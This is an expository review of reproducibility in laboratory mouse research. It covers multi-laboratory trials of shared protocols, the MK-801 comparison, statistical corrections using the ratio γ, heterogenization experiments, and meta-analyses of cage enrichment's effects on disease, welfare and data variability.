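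The shared protocol specified a white square arena 28 centimetres across, lit at 50 lux, and an hour of acclimatization. It also specified three mice to a cage, a female experimenter, gloved handling by the tail, and testing between four and eight hours after the lights came on. In a further version, each laboratory tested some mice in dim light and some in bright, and some early and some late, but otherwise kept the shared protocol. The table gives the variance in distance travelled (on a logarithmic scale) from each source, with its share of the total.

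| Source of variance | Each laboratory's own protocol | Shared protocol | Shared protocol with light and hour varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effect differs between laboratories | 0.042 (29%) | 0.006 (8%) | 0.011 (14%) |
| General activity differs between laboratories | 0.054 (38%) | 0.016 (19%) | 0.024 (31%) |
| Mice differ within a laboratory | 0.048 (33%) | 0.063 (74%) | 0.042 (55%) |

The top row shows the treatment-by-laboratory interaction, which the shared protocol cut to a seventh of its value under the laboratories' own protocols. The factor by which the drug multiplied the distance typically differed between laboratories by about a third under their own protocols and by about an eighth under the shared one.

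The mice within each laboratory varied as much as before, if not slightly more. So the improvement came from laboratories choosing the same conditions, not from each controlling its own conditions more tightly. People call both practices "standardization", so they can easily credit one with the benefits of the other.

With 12 mice per group, applying the previous section's variance formula to these figures shows that a single laboratory's 95 per cent interval would cover the average drug effect about 44 per cent of the time under its own protocol, and about 82 per cent under the shared one. The first figure is close to the 48 per cent that Voelkl and colleagues got for single laboratories in their stroke simulations. The second is nearly as high as the simulations achieved with three laboratories, and it needs only one. But under the shared protocol, the average is taken only over laboratories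 that use that protocol, and a laboratory with a round black arena may still find a different effect.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with how the animals lived. A mouse covers a different distance in a small square box than in a large round one, and the drug may change the two distances by different proportions. Using the same arena partly means using the same measuring instrument, which even someone who firmly favors varying the animals could accept.

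The effect of MK-801 was also easy to detect. At the dose used in this comparison, all seven laboratories found a significant increase in distance under every protocol, so the shared protocol improved agreement about the size of the effect but not about whether it existed. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues later gave mice clozapine, an antipsychotic drug that reduces movement, in six laboratories that all followed a shared protocol. The higher dose had a significant effect in all six, but the lower dose did in only four. They add that laboratories which volunteer for such a project care more than most about the quality of their data.

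The shared protocol fixed the sex of the experimenter, handling, enclosure size and time of day, which are similar to four of the five suspected factors in the psilocybin trial. It did not fix the supplier, and the laboratories still agreed fairly well. That is mild evidence that the supplier matters little for this drug and this test, but the protocol changed everything else at once, so it doesn't show which of the other four factors matters. The deliberately varied version isolated time of day. Neither the hour nor the lighting altered the drug's effect, which may be why varying them brought the laboratories' results no closer together than the plain shared protocol did.

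### Standardization, differing protocols or bias

The seven-laboratory trial changes how we should read the stroke simulations, in which coverage rose from 48 per cent with one laboratory to 87 per cent with four. Those simulations were part of a larger set that Voelkl and colleagues based on 440 published studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Across the set, using several laboratories raised coverage by up to 42 percentage points. For the median treatment, 85 per cent of the variation among study results was beyond what chance would produce.

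The simulations do not show how much of that spread standardization caused, because the studies also differed in species, procedure and rigour. For example, researchers who know which animals they cooled may slightly underestimate the damage in those animals.

Voelkl and colleagues reply that such bias inflates the average effect, and that there is no evidence that correcting for it would bring studies' results closer together. This reply seems to overlook that if careless studies overstate a benefit and careful ones do not, the bias increases the spread as well as the average. How much it increases the spread in these 440 studies is unknown.

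Six-sevenths of the interaction in the MK-801 trial disappeared when the laboratories agreed on a protocol. Würbel could fairly answer that this supports his argument, because each laboratory's protocol was a local standard, and a laboratory that had used several arenas and light levels would have seen some of the variation in its own data. But differences between laboratories and the lack of variation within each one suggest different remedies. Laboratories can address the first by agreeing on a protocol, though their results may then hold only under that protocol.

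Voelkl and colleagues' practical advice holds whatever makes laboratories differ, because animals from several laboratories give a better estimate of the average effect than the same number from one. The exception is very small experiments, such as those with 12 animals in all. Splitting these between laboratories made real effects easier to miss, because the confidence intervals were wider and included zero more often. They suggest dividing an experiment between laboratories only if it would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect in a single laboratory. Many animal experiments do not meet that threshold.

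Voelkl and colleagues report a false positive rate close to 5 per cent for every design in their simulations, but they drew treated and control animals from identical distributions. This leaves out treatments that help in some laboratories, harm in others and have no effect on average, which are the ones most likely to mislead a single laboratory.

### Correcting the result of a single laboratory

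Most researchers cannot recruit six other laboratories. Kafkafi, Golani and colleagues, including Würbel, proposed a statistical substitute in *Addressing reproducibility in single-laboratory phenotyping experiments* (2017). A researcher takes earlier data from several laboratories on the same kind of measurement, estimates the standard deviation of the interaction, and uses it to enlarge the standard error of the new result. Jaljuli and colleagues later modified the method by dividing the standard deviation of the interaction by s, the standard deviation among animals treated alike. This ratio, γ, has no units, so a laboratory that measures in inches can use a value from laboratories that measure in centimetres. With n animals per group, the standard error of a difference then grows from s√(2/n) to s√(2/n + 2γ²), and the researcher uses the larger figure to test the result.

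The size of the correction depends heavily on which experiments are used to estimate γ. In the MK-801 trial, γ was about 0.94 when the laboratories used their own protocols and 0.31 when they shared one. For an experiment with 12 mice per group, the correction would multiply the standard error by 3.4 using the higher value and by 1.5 using the lower.

Jaljuli and colleagues had the same difficulty with real databases. Besides the correction described earlier, which used three loosely coordinated laboratories, they tried one based on a large international consortium whose members follow similar protocols. Across the 92 strain comparisons that both sources covered, the consortium-based correction kept 29 of the 30 differences that replicated, but it also accepted 24 per cent of those that did not. The correction based on the loosely coordinated laboratories accepted only 10 per cent of the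 differences that did not replicate, but it detected just 61 per cent of those that did.

The method has had little testing on drugs. Jaljuli and colleagues could check only a few comparisons involving the antidepressant fluoxetine. The original study had detected 3 of the 13 that proved replicable, and 1 of those 3 remained after correction.

A researcher who uses the method also has to decide which laboratories the result should hold in. The smaller γ is right for a claim about laboratories that follow one protocol. A claim that a drug makes mice run further, without specifying a protocol, requires the larger γ, and fewer such claims will hold up when it is used.

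## Experiments that vary conditions on purpose

The statistical correction widens a laboratory's error bars after the experiment is over. Würbel's own remedy, heterogenization, deliberately varies conditions within the experiment, so that the data already include part of the variation expected between laboratories. Most tests of this idea compare two inbred strains of mouse instead of a drug and a placebo. Researchers usually use C57BL/6 and the generally more anxious DBA/2, and check whether repeated experiments find the same difference between them.

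In the earliest test, in 2009, Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Würbel reused results from 432 mice that three laboratories had tested for a study of cage enrichment. They sorted the results into virtual experiments, some with only mice that had lived under the same conditions and others with mice from different conditions. According to Katsnelson's news report *Are lab standards harmful?*, Würbel said that the uniform experiments gave almost ten times as many false positives as the mixed ones.

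Regrouping favors the mixed experiments, though, because they all draw on the same mixture of conditions and so are bound to resemble one another. The result shows that conditions mattered for these mice, but not that a researcher could plan enough variation in advance. Richard Paylor of Baylor College of Medicine commented at the time that nobody yet had a practical way to do that.

Richter, Garner, Auer and colleagues planned the variation in advance in *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments* (2010). They compared standardized and deliberately varied designs across four replicate experiments, varying only two factors. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, the team's 2011 report on a larger trial, describes the 2010 outcome as "almost perfect reproducibility" but warns that separate laboratories might differ far more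 than those replicates did.

### Six laboratories and 384 mice

For the 2011 trial, laboratories in Giessen, Münster, Mannheim, Munich, Zürich and Utrecht each ordered 64 female mice, 32 of each strain. Each laboratory put half its mice into a standardized experiment and half into a heterogenized one, run a week or two apart. Three laboratories began with the standardized experiment and three with the heterogenized one.

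In the standardized experiment, every mouse was 12 weeks old at testing and had tissue paper for a nest. In the heterogenized experiment, half the mice were 8 weeks old and half were 16. Half of each age group had a plastic shelter, and the other half had a climbing structure and a ladder. Each laboratory assigned one cage of four mice per strain to each of the four combinations of age and housing.

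After three weeks in these cages, all the mice took the same five tests in the same order. The experimenters timed how soon a mouse crossed a low barrier and how long it clung to a vertical pole. They then watched it on a raised ring with open and walled sections, in an empty arena, and in the same arena with a pine cone in the middle. The laboratories shared a supplier and the main housing rules but kept their own food, bedding, lighting, apparatus and staff. Three laboratories tested the mice in their active phase and three in their resting phase.

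For each of 29 measures, the team calculated an F-ratio, which compares how much the strain difference varied between laboratories with how much the mice varied within them. A ratio of about 1 would mean that laboratories disagreed no more than chance predicts. The published ratios average 6.3 for the standardized design and 4.8 for the heterogenized one. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and was no longer significant (p = 0.076) once the analysis accounted for each mouse's block of cages.

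The effect was in the right direction but much too weak to offset the differences between laboratories. Some results still contradicted each other. In the heterogenized experiments, DBA/2 mice explored the pine cone for much longer than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich.

### Overlapping measures and an ambiguous ratio

In May 2013 *Nature Methods* published two letters that reanalysed the 2010 data. Wolfinger wrote one, and Würbel, Richter and Garner (2013) replied to it in the same issue. In the other, critics objected that the 2010 analysis had treated 36 behavioural measures as 36 separate pieces of evidence, although some were related. For example, a mouse at the edge of an arena cannot also be in the centre, and a bold mouse tends to be bold in several tests. When the critics kept only the measures that seemed independent, they could no longer detect any advantage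 for heterogenization. This makes the 2010 result much less secure, but it does not prove that there was no advantage, because using fewer measures also reduces statistical power.

The same objection applies to the 2011 trial, perhaps more strongly. Six of its 29 measures record how often a mouse entered one of two zones around the pine cone, how long it stayed there or how far it moved there. The average F-ratio for those six fell from 12.4 in the standardized design to 4.9 in the heterogenized one. For the other 23 it barely changed, from 4.75 to 4.74. Choosing the six after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but they all come from one ten-minute test of the same animals, so they are more like one finding than six.

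The F-ratio is also ambiguous, because it can fall either when laboratories agree more or when the mice within each laboratory vary more. In the notation used earlier, its expected value is roughly

1 + n × s²(TL) ÷ (2s²)

where n is the number of mice per strain in each laboratory. With n = 16 and s(TL) = 3, raising s from 4 to 5 lowers the ratio from 5.5 to 3.9, even though the true results of the laboratories are exactly as far apart as before.

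Something like this probably happened in 2011. Variation within laboratories was larger under heterogenization for 23 of the 29 measures in DBA/2 mice and for 18 of the 29 in C57BL/6 mice. This increase is still useful if it makes researchers less confident in a result from their own laboratory, but the statistical correction has the same effect without requiring extra cages.

### The same laboratory at another hour or in another week

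Later researchers looked for factors to vary that would improve reproducibility more than age and enrichment. In *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2019) varied the time of day at which mice were tested. They kept 48 female mice in cages of three and tested one mouse from each cage shortly before the lights went off at 9 a.m., one around 11 a.m. and one in the late afternoon.

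In several standard tests of anxiety, DBA/2 mice were clearly more anxious than C57BL/6 mice in the morning, around 11 a.m., or at both times, but not in the late afternoon. In a maze that tested learning, differences appeared only in the morning. Two laboratories with the same mice and equipment could therefore publish conflicting results if one tested in the morning and the other in the late afternoon. The 11 a.m. and late-afternoon sessions both fell in the dark, active part of the mice's cycle, so daytime sleepiness does not fully explain the pattern.

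Bodden and colleagues then regrouped the data. Each of three standardized "replicates" contained mice tested at one time of day, and each of three heterogenized ones contained mice from two times. The heterogenized replicates agreed better with one another (p = 0.001), but this was almost certain to happen once the strain difference varied with time of day. If the true strain differences at the three times are a, b and c, the standardized replicates estimate a, b and c. If each heterogenized replicate is an even mix, the three estimate the averages of a and b, of a and c, and of b and c. Those averages always lie exactly half as far from the overall mean as a, b and c do, so the variance between replicates falls to a quarter. The more informative result is that the strain difference depends on the time of day. Bodden and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether varying the time of day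 would make results from separate laboratories agree better.

Splitting a study into batches is a less precise way to vary conditions but may cover more of them. Paylor had suggested running an experiment in several batches on different days. The 2011 team thought this might work but disliked the lack of control, since nobody can predict how much the days will differ.

In 2020 Vanessa von Kortzfleisch and colleagues at Münster tested a version of this approach by dividing an experiment into "mini-experiments" several weeks apart. Noise, temperature and similar conditions differed slightly between them, according to analytica-world's *Animal-based research*. The researchers ran the whole experiment four times in this form and four times in the usual form, and the results agreed better with one another when the experiment was divided. Because these were real, planned replicates, they are stronger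 evidence than regrouped data, but they all took place in one laboratory.

Karp, Wilson and colleagues (2020), most of them at AstraZeneca, applied the same idea to drug development in *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy*. Researchers at the company use mice with tumours to test cancer treatments that recruit the immune system. Results vary so much within and between studies that researchers normally use large groups and still repeat the study. Karp and colleagues instead ran three independent batches, with six to eight mice per group in each, and analysed them together.

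Karp and colleagues argue that running an experiment in batches saves animals because the researcher no longer needs a separate replication. That seems plausible where a laboratory would have repeated the study, but a laboratory that would have run only one small experiment will use more mice. The evidence from Karp and colleagues consists of case studies and simulations. Unlike the Münster team, they did not run a set of batched and unbatched studies to see which kind gave more consistent results.

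### More experimenters, more breeders

By this time heterogenization had influential supporters. Specialists in animal biology, experimental design and statistics met in Switzerland in March 2019 and recommended that it replace strict standardization (Voelkl, 2020). But the successful experiments had compared replicates within a single laboratory, and later trials across several laboratories went badly.

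The experimenter seemed a very promising factor to vary, because experimenters affect many results, laboratories ordinarily cannot share one, and few researchers want a finding that holds for only one technician. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022) ran the same strain comparison in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück. Four people in each laboratory tested about 12 mice of each strain, without knowing which design their results would go into. One person's results formed the standardized experiment. The heterogenized experiment had the same number of mice, with four per strain from each of the other three people.

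Heterogenization made no detectable difference to how well the three laboratories agreed (p = 0.31). To check whether this result depended on who was assigned to which design, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues tried ten other assignments, and heterogenization significantly improved agreement in only one. They had recorded 20 measures but analysed only ten that were not strongly correlated, which avoids most of the double counting critics found in the 2010 experiment. With ten measures from three laboratories, the experiment could still have missed a modest benefit.

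The breakdown of the variance suggests that any benefit from using several experimenters would have been small. For the median measure, the laboratory accounted for 25 per cent of the variance and the experimenter for only 5 per cent. If these shares also roughly describe how much the strain difference varies, a laboratory with one experimenter would contribute 30 units of variance, and one with three would contribute 25 plus a third of 5, or about 26.7. The typical gap between laboratories would shrink by about 6 per cent. Each experimenter also worked with a separate batch of mice at a different time, so the 5 per cent includes whatever changed between batches. Splitting an experiment into batches may therefore do little to make its results carry over to another laboratory.

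In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues varied where the mice came from. Six laboratories tested male mice of one strain. For the standardized design, each laboratory bought 24 mice from one breeding site, and no two laboratories used the same site. For the heterogenized design, each laboratory bought six mice from each of the other five sites. One experimenter took the same equipment to all six laboratories, and the team recorded 14 outcomes, including body weight, plus-maze behaviour and blood chemistry.

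The test laboratory accounted for an average of 15.3 per cent of the variance in both designs. Mixing the sources did not make the mice more varied. Across 84 comparisons (14 outcomes in six laboratories), the mixed group was more variable in 45 and less variable in 39, about what would be expected by chance. Jaric and colleagues suggest that professional breeders may keep their animals in very similar ways, and the six breeding sites belonged to only three companies.

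This is a clear negative result, but Jaric and colleagues included no drug and no second strain. Unlike the other trials, theirs compared the average mouse in each laboratory, not the effect of a treatment. A breeder can have little effect on a mouse's weight and still change how it responds to a drug or an infection. A trial like this one would probably have missed the gut bacteria that protected some vendors' mice from *Salmonella*.

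### Which factors are worth varying

Varying a factor makes a treatment effect more reproducible only if the factor interacts with the treatment. If the reaction norms are parallel, for example, a change in room temperature shifts every mouse's score equally, with or without the drug. Temperature differences then don't make laboratories disagree about the drug's effect, so varying temperature cannot bring their estimates closer together.

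The factor must also differ between the laboratories or replicates. This requirement gets less attention, but it explains much about the trials.

| Factor varied | Replicates compared | Did the standardized replicates differ in it? | Agreement under heterogenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and enrichment (2011) | Six laboratories | No, all used the same age and nest material | Slightly better |
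| Time of day (Bodden and colleagues) | Three regrouped sets in one laboratory | Yes, and in little else | Clearly better |
| Batch (2020) | Four experiments in one laboratory | Yes | Better |
| Experimenter (von Kortzfleisch and colleagues) | Three laboratories | Yes, and in much else | No detectable change |
| Light and hour (Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues) | Seven laboratories | No, all followed the shared protocol | No better |
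| Breeding site (Jaric and colleagues) | Six laboratories | Yes, and in much else | No change |

In the 2011 trial, all the standardized laboratories used mice of the same age, so age could not have caused the laboratories' results to differ. Varying age could help only indirectly, by making the mice differ in ways that happened to resemble the effects of food, lighting or staff. The same applies to light and time of day in the MK-801 trial. Heterogenization worked best where the replicates came from one building and differed mainly in what the researchers varied.

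A single factor is unlikely to do as well across laboratories. In the running example, the drug's true effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, or a variance of 9. Halving the standard deviation means reducing the variance to 2.25, so the factors a researcher varies would have to cause at least three-quarters of the original variance, even if varying them removed their contribution completely. For most drugs and tests, the disagreement between laboratories probably has many small causes, though there may be some for which time of day alone causes three-quarters of it.

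No factor reliably changes the results of every experiment. Time of day changed the difference between strains in the Münster anxiety tests but not the effect of MK-801 on how far mice ran. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues suspect the drug's effect was too strong for time of day to alter. They think genetic variation might have more effect than environmental variation, and mention PEERS, a platform that rates how likely different factors are to influence an experiment. A researcher who already knows that a factor changes the effect of a treatment may want to study that factor directly, with enough animals at each level. Heterogenization is most useful for factors that may matter but are of no interest in themselves, such as who picked up the mouse.

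It is better to vary the batch, or ideally the laboratory, than any single named factor. Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues call the laboratory an "umbrella factor" because changing it changes many known and unknown conditions at once. Changing the batch does the same on a smaller scale. The drawback is that if a drug works in the March batch and fails in the May batch, researchers won't know which condition made the difference.

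### What blocks do for statistical power

Würbel told Katsnelson that heterogenization does not require more mice, although "that's what everybody thinks". He is partly right. If a drug adds 6 seconds, and the standard deviation among mice tested in the same light is 4 seconds, the formula for group size gives 8 mice per group. Researchers might instead test half of each group in dim light, where undrugged mice average 45 seconds, and half in bright light, where they average 35. If the analysis ignores the lighting, the standard deviation rises to 6.4 seconds and each group needs 19 mice. If it treats each light level as a block, the ten-second difference between dim and bright cancels out, and about 8 mice per group are enough.

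Karp and colleagues simulated experiments with three batches and five animals per group in each batch. Analyses that pooled the batches and ignored the differences between them missed more real effects as those differences grew. Analyses that took account of batch kept their power however much the batches differed in baseline tumour growth.

Blocking cannot remove the interaction between drug and batch, though, and that interaction is the reason to vary conditions. If the drug adds 9 seconds in one batch and 3 in another, the researcher has to decide how to analyze the difference. A fixed-effects analysis treats the batches as the only ones of interest and tests whether the drug worked in them on average. A random-effects analysis treats them as a sample of all the batches that might have been run, and counts the variation between them as uncertainty about the next one. Karp and colleagues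 prefer random effects because they want conclusions that hold beyond the batches tested, but they found that this analysis loses more power as the treatment effect becomes more variable.

In their simulations, both analyses had a false positive rate of about 5 per cent. But these simulations, like the stroke simulations, left out treatments whose benefits and harms cancel out on average. A fixed-effects analysis would too often classify such treatments as effective.

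Würbel's assurance about numbers therefore holds for a claim about the conditions tested. A claim about conditions in general needs more data, because a few batches, like a few laboratories, show only roughly how much the effect varies. A 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate with three batches and 2.6 with six, instead of the usual 2. For the same number of mice, several small batches are usually better than a few large ones, provided that each still contains both treated and control animals.

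## Experiments and pooled studies comparing barren with enriched cages

Wolfer, Litvin and colleagues (2004), in *Laboratory animal welfare*, kept half of 432 mice in barren cages and half in enriched ones, because some researchers feared that better housing would make results less precise and harder to reproduce. These were the same mice that Richter, Garner and Würbel regrouped in 2009.

### Nine replicates in three laboratories

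Each of the three laboratories ran the experiment three times, using females of two inbred strains and their hybrid offspring. From weaning until nine weeks of age, the mice lived either in small cages with sawdust or in much larger ones with a shelter. Twice a week the keepers added something to the larger cages, such as straw, bark, a tunnel, a branch, or food pellets hidden in the sawdust. At ten weeks every mouse took four behavioural tests. In the three that measured exploration, mice from the enriched cages explored more and seemed less anxious.

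In *Environmental enrichment does not disrupt standardization* (Würbel, 2005), differences among mice of the same strain and housing in the same replicate accounted for an average of 60 per cent of the variance in test results, ranging from 40 to 84 per cent depending on the measure. Enrichment did not detectably change this share, except for the number of droppings left on one of the mazes. The treatment-by-laboratory interaction (here, strain differences that depended on the laboratory) averaged 7.6 per cent, and enrichment had no significant effect on that either. So the barren cages did not make the mice detectably more alike, which was supposed to be one of their advantages.

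The laboratories accounted for only 5.2 per cent of the variance, and the replicates within them for 3.1 per cent. This surprised Würbel, because the laboratories had matched only the cages, the enrichment, the light phase, the apparatus and the test procedures. He took it as a reason to doubt that closer matching would help. But apparatus and procedure were also much of what the shared protocol fixed in the MK-801 trial, and that protocol removed most of the disagreement about the drug. The laboratories in the cage experiment had therefore probably already matched the conditions that matter.

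### How much enrichment a mouse needs

The enriched cages in the 2004 experiment were bigger, had more in them and were changed more often than the barren ones, so the experiment could not show how much enrichment a laboratory needs to provide. Bailoo and colleagues, again including Würbel, compared four levels of housing, from a cage with only bedding to a laboratory cage joined to a large pet cage. They used 192 young female mice, half from an inbred strain and half from an outbred one, housed in groups of three. They expected welfare to improve with each level.

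Mice in the richest housing hardly ever performed stereotypies, but mice in the two intermediate levels of enrichment performed them about as much as mice with bedding alone. The inbred mice gnawed the bars most in the cages that had a nest, a tunnel and a shelter. Mice in the richest housing were also out of sight more often, so the observers might have missed some stereotypies. Bailoo and colleagues think this unlikely, because the cage bars stayed in view and a mouse cannot do much circling or backflipping inside a shelter.

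Results on the other measures were less consistent. In the outbred strain, the droppings of mice from the two richest levels contained less of the breakdown products of stress hormones, but in the inbred strain housing made no overall difference. Housing also had no detectable effect on how long mice of either strain spent on the open arms of the plus-maze. Inbred mice from the two richest levels travelled further in the maze, but those from the richest level travelled less than the others in an open arena.

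Bailoo and colleagues interpret both results as signs of lower anxiety, reasoning that a bold mouse explores a maze and a calm mouse soon gets used to an arena. The second interpretation is doubtful. The distance mice travelled fell over the four days of testing in every group, with no detectable difference in how fast it fell, and the mice from the richest housing also spent more time in the corners. The same data could support the opposite conclusion, that enrichment makes mice nervous.

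A test of optimism was also inconclusive. Mice learned that an open hole at one end of a row meant food and an open hole at the other end did not. The researchers then opened holes in between to see which mice would check them for food. The responses showed no consistent relation to housing, but only six mice per strain at each level took the test, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Gygax, Fortes and colleagues (2024), in *Rattling the cage*, found a similar contrast using laboratory cages that many researchers would call enriched. Switzerland has different housing standards for pet and laboratory mice, and people there have argued about whether the pet standard is a necessity or a luxury. The team therefore kept 64 laboratory mice, of both sexes and two strains, in one kind of housing or the other from 4 to 13 weeks of age. The laboratory cages contained shredded paper, a cotton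 nest pad, a plastic house, a tunnel and a gnawing stick. The pet cages had nearly seven times the floor area, up to 40 centimetres of bedding, running wheels, shelves, ropes, a hammock and a sand bath.

Stereotypies occurred almost exclusively in the laboratory cages. Mice in these cages also spent much of their active time climbing on the lid. The pet cages had more bars, but the mice in them climbed less, so Gygax and colleagues suspect that lid-climbing is often a response to a poor cage rather than just something mice like to do. Mice in pet cages spent most of the light hours down in the bedding, although they had several ready-made shelters.

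The study was exploratory and used only 16 cages, and the observers could see which kind of cage the mice were in. These limitations hardly matter for a difference as large as the one in stereotypies. *Evaluation of different types of enrichment*, a study of female mice, also reports significantly less stereotypy in enriched housing.

These results don't show which part of the richest housing caused the effects. Bailoo and colleagues point out that theirs combined more space, different bedding changes, more objects and regular novelty. Gygax and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra space alone did not improve measures of welfare. This suggests that the contents matter more, although deep bedding and a wheel take up space. The results also don't show that nesting material is useless. A nest can keep a mouse warm even if it doesn't stop the mouse from gnawing the bars, and Bailoo's team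 did not measure temperatures inside the cages.

Domínguez-Oliva, Hernández-Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental enrichment for laboratory rats and mice*, review the effects of enrichment on healthy animals and find similarly uneven results. Enriched rodents usually have lower stress hormones and seem less anxious. But some studies found no hormonal difference, and one found that enrichment made male mice of a common inbred strain calmer and females more anxious. That makes it harder to generalize from the 2004 experiment, in which enriched females were consistently calmer.

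### Disease and death in 214 studies

Cait and colleagues compared deaths and disease severity in conventional and enriched housing, outcomes that are harder to explain away than time spent in a corner. They screened about 10,000 publications and pooled 214 studies that recorded either outcome, covering 6,495 mice and rats. They chose diseases that stress worsens in people and registered their plan in advance. The "conventional" cages in these studies were mostly barren. Of the 71 studies that described them, 57 supplied no nesting material or shelter.

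The table gives the difference between the two kinds of housing in standard deviations. A positive figure means that animals in conventional cages were worse off.

| Disease | Studies | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.88) |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10 | 0.72 (0.35 to 1.09) |
| Stroke | 56 | 0.87 (0.59 to 1.15) |
| Signs of anxiety | 28 | 0.91 (0.56 to 1.25) |
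| Signs of depression | 26 | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.49) |

If the measurements follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.71 means that the average animal in a conventional cage had worse cancer than about three-quarters of the animals in enriched cages. For signs of depression, the proportion is nearly nine-tenths.

Thirty-eight studies had usable data on deaths. Their combined hazard ratio was 1.48, meaning that at any given time an animal in a conventional cage was 48 per cent more likely to die than one in an enriched cage. The result was similar whether or not researchers had given the animals a disease. Median survival could be calculated in the 15 studies with enough deaths, and it was about 9 per cent shorter in conventional cages. For a mouse that would otherwise live two years, that is a loss of roughly two months.

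Many of the underlying studies had weak methods. Only 35 per cent reported that the person measuring the outcome did not know how the animal had been housed. Among studies that kept animals in groups, 55 per cent analysed each animal as an independent case, even though cage-mates share the same conditions. Nine small studies reported differences of more than three standard deviations, with nothing comparable in the opposite direction, which suggests that some small studies with null results were never published.

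Cait and colleagues have reasonable answers to most of this. The largest estimate they know of for the bias from unblinded assessment is 0.19 standard deviations, well below their average effect of 0.74. Counting animals wrongly would exaggerate a study's stated precision, but the effects became slightly larger when they ignored that precision. They also dropped the nine extreme studies from their later analyses. That does not correct for missing null results, so the true effects on disease are probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The mortality data showed no sign of missing null results, and unblinded assessment is unlikely to bias the recording of deaths.

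They rate the evidence as high quality and think that more data would be unlikely to change the estimates. They seem right about the direction of the effects but too confident about their sizes. In the stroke studies, for example, about three-quarters of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. The pattern also has at least one possible exception, as two studies of dengue fever found milder infections in conventional cages.

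### Harm from the cage or benefit from the wheel

The bigger difficulty is that "enriched" usually meant having a running wheel. Of the 160 disease studies that Cait and colleagues classified by the resources supplied, 78 gave the enriched animals only a wheel, 64 gave them a wheel and other things, and 18 gave them no wheel. Only 24 of the disease studies supplied extra nesting material, always alongside a wheel. Of the 34 mortality studies, 23 supplied only a wheel.

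This is nearly the reverse of what specialists recommend. In *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*, Ratuski and Weary (2022) found that 18 of 29 review articles recommended nesting material for mice, while only one recommended running wheels, and only conditionally. They also found that a cage with nesting material is the enriched condition in some recent studies and the unenriched control in others. The pooled results on disease and death are therefore good evidence for wheels but rather weak evidence for nests and shelters.

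If mice with wheels are healthier than mice without them, there are two possible explanations. Being unable to run may deprive mice of something they need and make them ill, or running may benefit any mouse, even a healthy one. Cait and colleagues favour the first explanation and propose treating conventional housing as a deprivation and better housing as the normal baseline. They may well be right, but the difference between two groups cannot show which one is normal.

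The stroke results look at least partly like a benefit of exercise. Housing had a fairly small effect on the volume of damaged brain tissue, 0.39 standard deviations, and a much larger one on how well the animals moved and learned afterwards: 1.05 for staying on a rotating rod, 1.06 for walking along a tapered beam and 1.41 for finding a platform in a water maze. An animal that spends its recovery running and climbing is practising for some of these tests. Cait and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that animals in both groups were often housed alone in bare cages for the first day after surgery, when most of the tissue damage occurs.

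If exercise alone explained the effect of housing, the effect should be smaller in studies without running wheels. Cait and colleagues found no significant difference between types of resource, but with only 18 studies in the group without wheels, they could have missed one. They suspect they missed something, because two-thirds of all the studies didn't describe their conventional cages adequately and they had to assume the local legal minimum. A better test would be an experiment with a third group of animals that have space, nests and burrows but no wheel.

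In 32 per cent of the studies, the animals lived alone. Isolation does not explain the difference between the two kinds of housing, because the analysis excluded studies in which only one group was solitary. The effect also did not differ detectably between solitary and group-housed animals. But a rat living alone with a wheel is not well housed, and the wheel may be making up for the lack of company.

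Whether a running wheel prevents harm or adds a benefit makes little difference to the animals' welfare. If rodents want a wheel and live longer with one, that is a good reason to provide it. But the distinction matters a great deal to the claim that barren cages produce abnormal subjects, because that claim depends on whether the animals with a wheel or those without one are normal.

Using sicker animals misleads researchers about a treatment only if housing changes the treatment's effect, and Cait and colleagues cite cases in which it did. Epidermal growth factor, for example, improved recovery from stroke in rats with better housing but not in rats from conventional cages. Cait and colleagues did not estimate how common such cases are, and say that doing so would take a new meta-analysis.

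### Whether enrichment makes data more variable

André, Gau and colleagues (2018), in *Laboratory mouse housing conditions can be improved using common environmental enrichment*, tested enrichment that a laboratory might adopt. They gave some mice a cotton pad to shred for a nest and others a pad and a plastic igloo, while the rest got nothing. They used 360 mice of two inbred strains and both sexes, in three cohorts spread over 13 months, and took 164 measurements ranging from hearing to blood chemistry.

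Enrichment changed the coefficient of variation for 52 to 63 per cent of the measures, depending on the strain and the type of enrichment. Some coefficients rose and others fell, with no consistent pattern. Sex and cohort generally affected more measures than enrichment. André and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. A standard deviation calculated from ten mice, the usual group size in this experiment, has a standard error of nearly a quarter of its value, so some of the apparent changes are probably noise.

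They conclude that laboratories can introduce nests and shelters and still compare new results with old ones from barren cages. This is slightly too optimistic. Enrichment shifted the average of 43 per cent of the measures in one strain and 55 per cent in the other. In the open arena most of the shifts were between 1 and 15 per cent, enough to matter when comparing enriched mutant mice with barren-housed controls from an earlier year. But the averages of 94 and 84 per cent of the measures also differed between cohorts kept under supposedly identical conditions, so comparing mice from different years was already risky without enrichment.

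*The Contribution of Environmental Enrichment to Phenotypic Variation in Mice and Rats* (Kentner, Speno and colleagues, 2021) pooled 1,130 comparisons of variability from 281 studies and found no overall difference between enriched and standard housing. There were exceptions in both directions. On simple behavioural measures, such as distance travelled in an arena, untreated male rats were more variable in enriched housing, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.60 against 0.39 in standard group housing. Among animals given a drug, surgery or some other treatment, those in standard housing were more variable across all behavioural measures, averaging 0.67 against 0.56.

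If the figure for male rats applied directly to an experiment, enrichment would more than double the number of animals needed. If the figure for treated animals applied, enrichment would reduce the number by about 30 per cent. But neither exception is a good basis for a housing policy, because Kentner and colleagues tested many combinations of species, sex, treatment and measure, and some would reach significance by chance.

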